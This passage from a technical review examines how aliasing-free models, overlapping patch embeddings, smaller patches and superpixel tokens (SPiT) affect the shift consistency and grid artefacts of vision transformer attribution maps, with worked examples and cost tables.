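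Michaeli and Soudry also tested moving a crop window by up to 6 pixels and shifting images by fractions of a pixel with ordinary interpolation. In both tests, the alias-free model kept more of its worst-case accuracy than the ordinary, APS, CvT, Swin and plain ViT models. These results are better evidence for real camera movement than the cyclic-shift results, and they favour smoothing over choosing a grid.

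They did not measure attribution maps. A label consistency of 99.5% does not show that the maps are stable, because a nearly invariant score can still have an unstable gradient. Exact invariance would rule this out, and replacing the usual nonlinear functions with polynomials comes close to achieving it. On XCiT-Nano, this replacement raised whole-pixel consistency to 99.7% but lowered accuracy to 65.8%, from 70.4% for the otherwise identical alias-free model.

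The blur should help more directly with grid patterns. In the backward pass, a layer that discards positions gives each discarded position a zero gradient, and the blur then spreads the remaining gradients over the gaps. A filter strong enough to prevent aliasing also removes any pattern that repeats at the spacing of the kept positions. This argument covers only the linear part of each step. It is still unknown whether the complete model's maps are free of grid patterns, but a within-patch profile could show this.

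### Overlapping patches and convolutional stems

Overlap alone can remove the grid pattern without making the map consistent. If the example used the seven weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1) instead of its four, with the stride still at 4, each patch would share three pixels with the next. The weights on each pixel, summed over all the patches that contain it, would total 4, so equal token gradients would give a flat map.

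| | Tokens | Score | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 7, 1 | 50 | 20, 32, 44, 56, 44, 32, 20, 8 |
| Shifted by one pixel, then aligned | 5, 3 | 34 | 32, 36, 40, 36, 32, 28, 24, 28 |

Both maps rise and fall evenly, with no restarting ramp and no jump at a border. But the peak stays at the centre of a patch when the signal moves, so after inverse alignment it lies one pixel to the left of its original position. With adaptive tokenisation, by contrast, the map moved perfectly with the signal but kept its ramp. Overlap does make the score depend less on phase. The score ranges from 34 to 50 over the four phases, compared with 9 to 49 for the original patches.

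The weights in this example were chosen to add up evenly. Learned weights may not, so an overlapping embedding can still favour some pixel positions over others. So can a convolutional stem. XCiT has one, yet cyclic shifts change 9 to 16% of its predicted labels.

The only comparison of attributions with and without a stem uses B-cos networks. In these networks, a layer's output shrinks as the angle between its weights and its input grows, which encourages the weights to resemble the patterns they respond to. The whole network is equivalent to multiplying the input by a matrix that depends on that input, and this matrix provides the explanation. It plays the same role as the effective transformation in DAVE, but the training is designed to make it readable.

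Wróbel and colleagues visually compare these built-in explanations with DAVE's maps, for B-cos ViTs with and without a stem. They describe DAVE's maps as sharper, better aligned with objects and robust to whether the model has a stem. The comparison doesn't measure consistency under shifts or patterns inside the patches, so it can't show whether a stem reduces either defect.

### Smaller patches, down to single pixels

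Smaller patches leave fewer phases, but more tokens for attention to compare. A transformer layer with N tokens of length D needs about

12ND² + 2N²D

multiplications. The first term covers the matrices that act on each token separately and the second covers attention. The table applies this to the twelve layers of ViT-B, with D = 768 and a 224-pixel image.

| Patch width | Patches | Phases | Computation relative to 16-pixel patches |
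|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 256 | 1 |
| 8 | 784 | 64 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 16 | 26 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 4 | 230 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 1 | 2,900 |

Both defects can persist until the patches reach one pixel. With patches of two pixels and weights (1, 2), the example signal has the gradient map (0, 0, 4, 8, 2, 4, 0, 0). After a one-pixel shift and inverse alignment, the map is (0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 0, 0, 0). The pattern is finer and the attribution stays closer to the bright pixels, but the order of those pixels still reverses. A one-pixel shift replaces half the content of a two-pixel patch but only a sixteenth of a 16-pixel one, so consistency under small shifts does not necessarily improve steadily as patches shrink.

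If each token is a single pixel, each patch has only one position, so there can be no within-patch pattern. With a weight of 1, the example map becomes (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0) and moves with the signal. In a full model, every cyclic shift by whole pixels then reorders the tokens, so gradient maps are exactly equivariant to these shifts if the positional encoding is too. An absolute encoding would make the maps depend on position again, though not on patch phase. These conclusions follow from the construction, not from measurements of maps.

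### Superpixels

A superpixel is a connected group of similar pixels. *A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen et al., 2024) uses superpixels as tokens in a ViT called SPiT. The tokeniser starts with every pixel as its own region. In each round, a region merges with the neighbour whose average colour is most similar, unless a penalty on size stops it. On 224 × 224 images, four rounds reduce the 50,176 pixels to about 11,940, then 3,156, 795 and 197 regions, which is close to the 196 patches of ViT-B/16.

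Regions of different shapes do not fit a single embedding matrix directly. SPiT resizes the box around each region to a fixed number of pixels and blanks out whatever lies outside the region. It adds a blurred map of the region's position and shape in the image, and a summary of its texture, then multiplies everything by one shared matrix. SPiT's accuracy on ImageNet was about 80%, comparable to an ordinary ViT's, but it processed 641 images per second in training, compared with 793 for the ViT.

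Aasan and colleagues tested whether these tokens make attributions more faithful. For each model, they computed two attribution maps from its internal values. One comes from multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, much as attention rollout does, and the other from the main direction of variation among the token vectors. For comparison, they applied LIME to each model, using about 64 regions per image from a separate superpixel method.

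The maps were compared on two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the highest-scoring pixels are removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those pixels are kept, and a small fall is good. Both are averaged over removing or keeping the top 1, 5, 20 and 50% of pixels.

For the ordinary ViT, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.244, while the two internal maps had 0.160 and 0.206. For SPiT, both internal maps did better than LIME on this measure. A t-test on the difference between SPiT's attention map and LIME gave t = 6.54 with 49,664 degrees of freedom, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If the test paired the two maps for each image, as the degrees of freedom suggest, the average difference was about 3% of the standard deviation of the differences. On sufficiency, SPiT's internal maps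 came closer to LIME than the ordinary ViT's did, but did not beat it.

The comparison also uses coarser regions for LIME than for SPiT's maps. Each of LIME's 64 regions covers about 1.6% of the image, so the test that removes 1% of the pixels deletes less than one region. A fairer test would give LIME the same superpixels that SPiT uses as tokens.

SPiT's main experiments cover classification, faithfulness and segmentation but not shifts, so the consistency of its maps under shifts can only be inferred from the method. Merging depends on colour differences between neighbours rather than a fixed grid, so most regions away from the image border should move with the content. Exact equivariance is unlikely, however, because SPiT encodes each region's absolute position. Its size penalty also compares each region with the average over the whole image, so new content at the border can change merges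 elsewhere. In areas of nearly uniform colour, a slight change in brightness can also alter which neighbours merge, as in the near ties between grids.

SPiT's pixel-level gradients still pass through a shared matrix. Any pattern in the matrix's weights would be stretched to fit each region, so it could still appear in the gradients but would no longer repeat every 16 pixels. The attention maps avoid this pattern because they give each region a single score, as patch-level maps do for each square.

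As with learned upsampling, the sharp outlines in those maps come from the image, so assigning random scores to the same superpixels would again be a useful control. If a superpixel contains both a lesion and similar tissue beside it, the map cannot show which of the two the model used.
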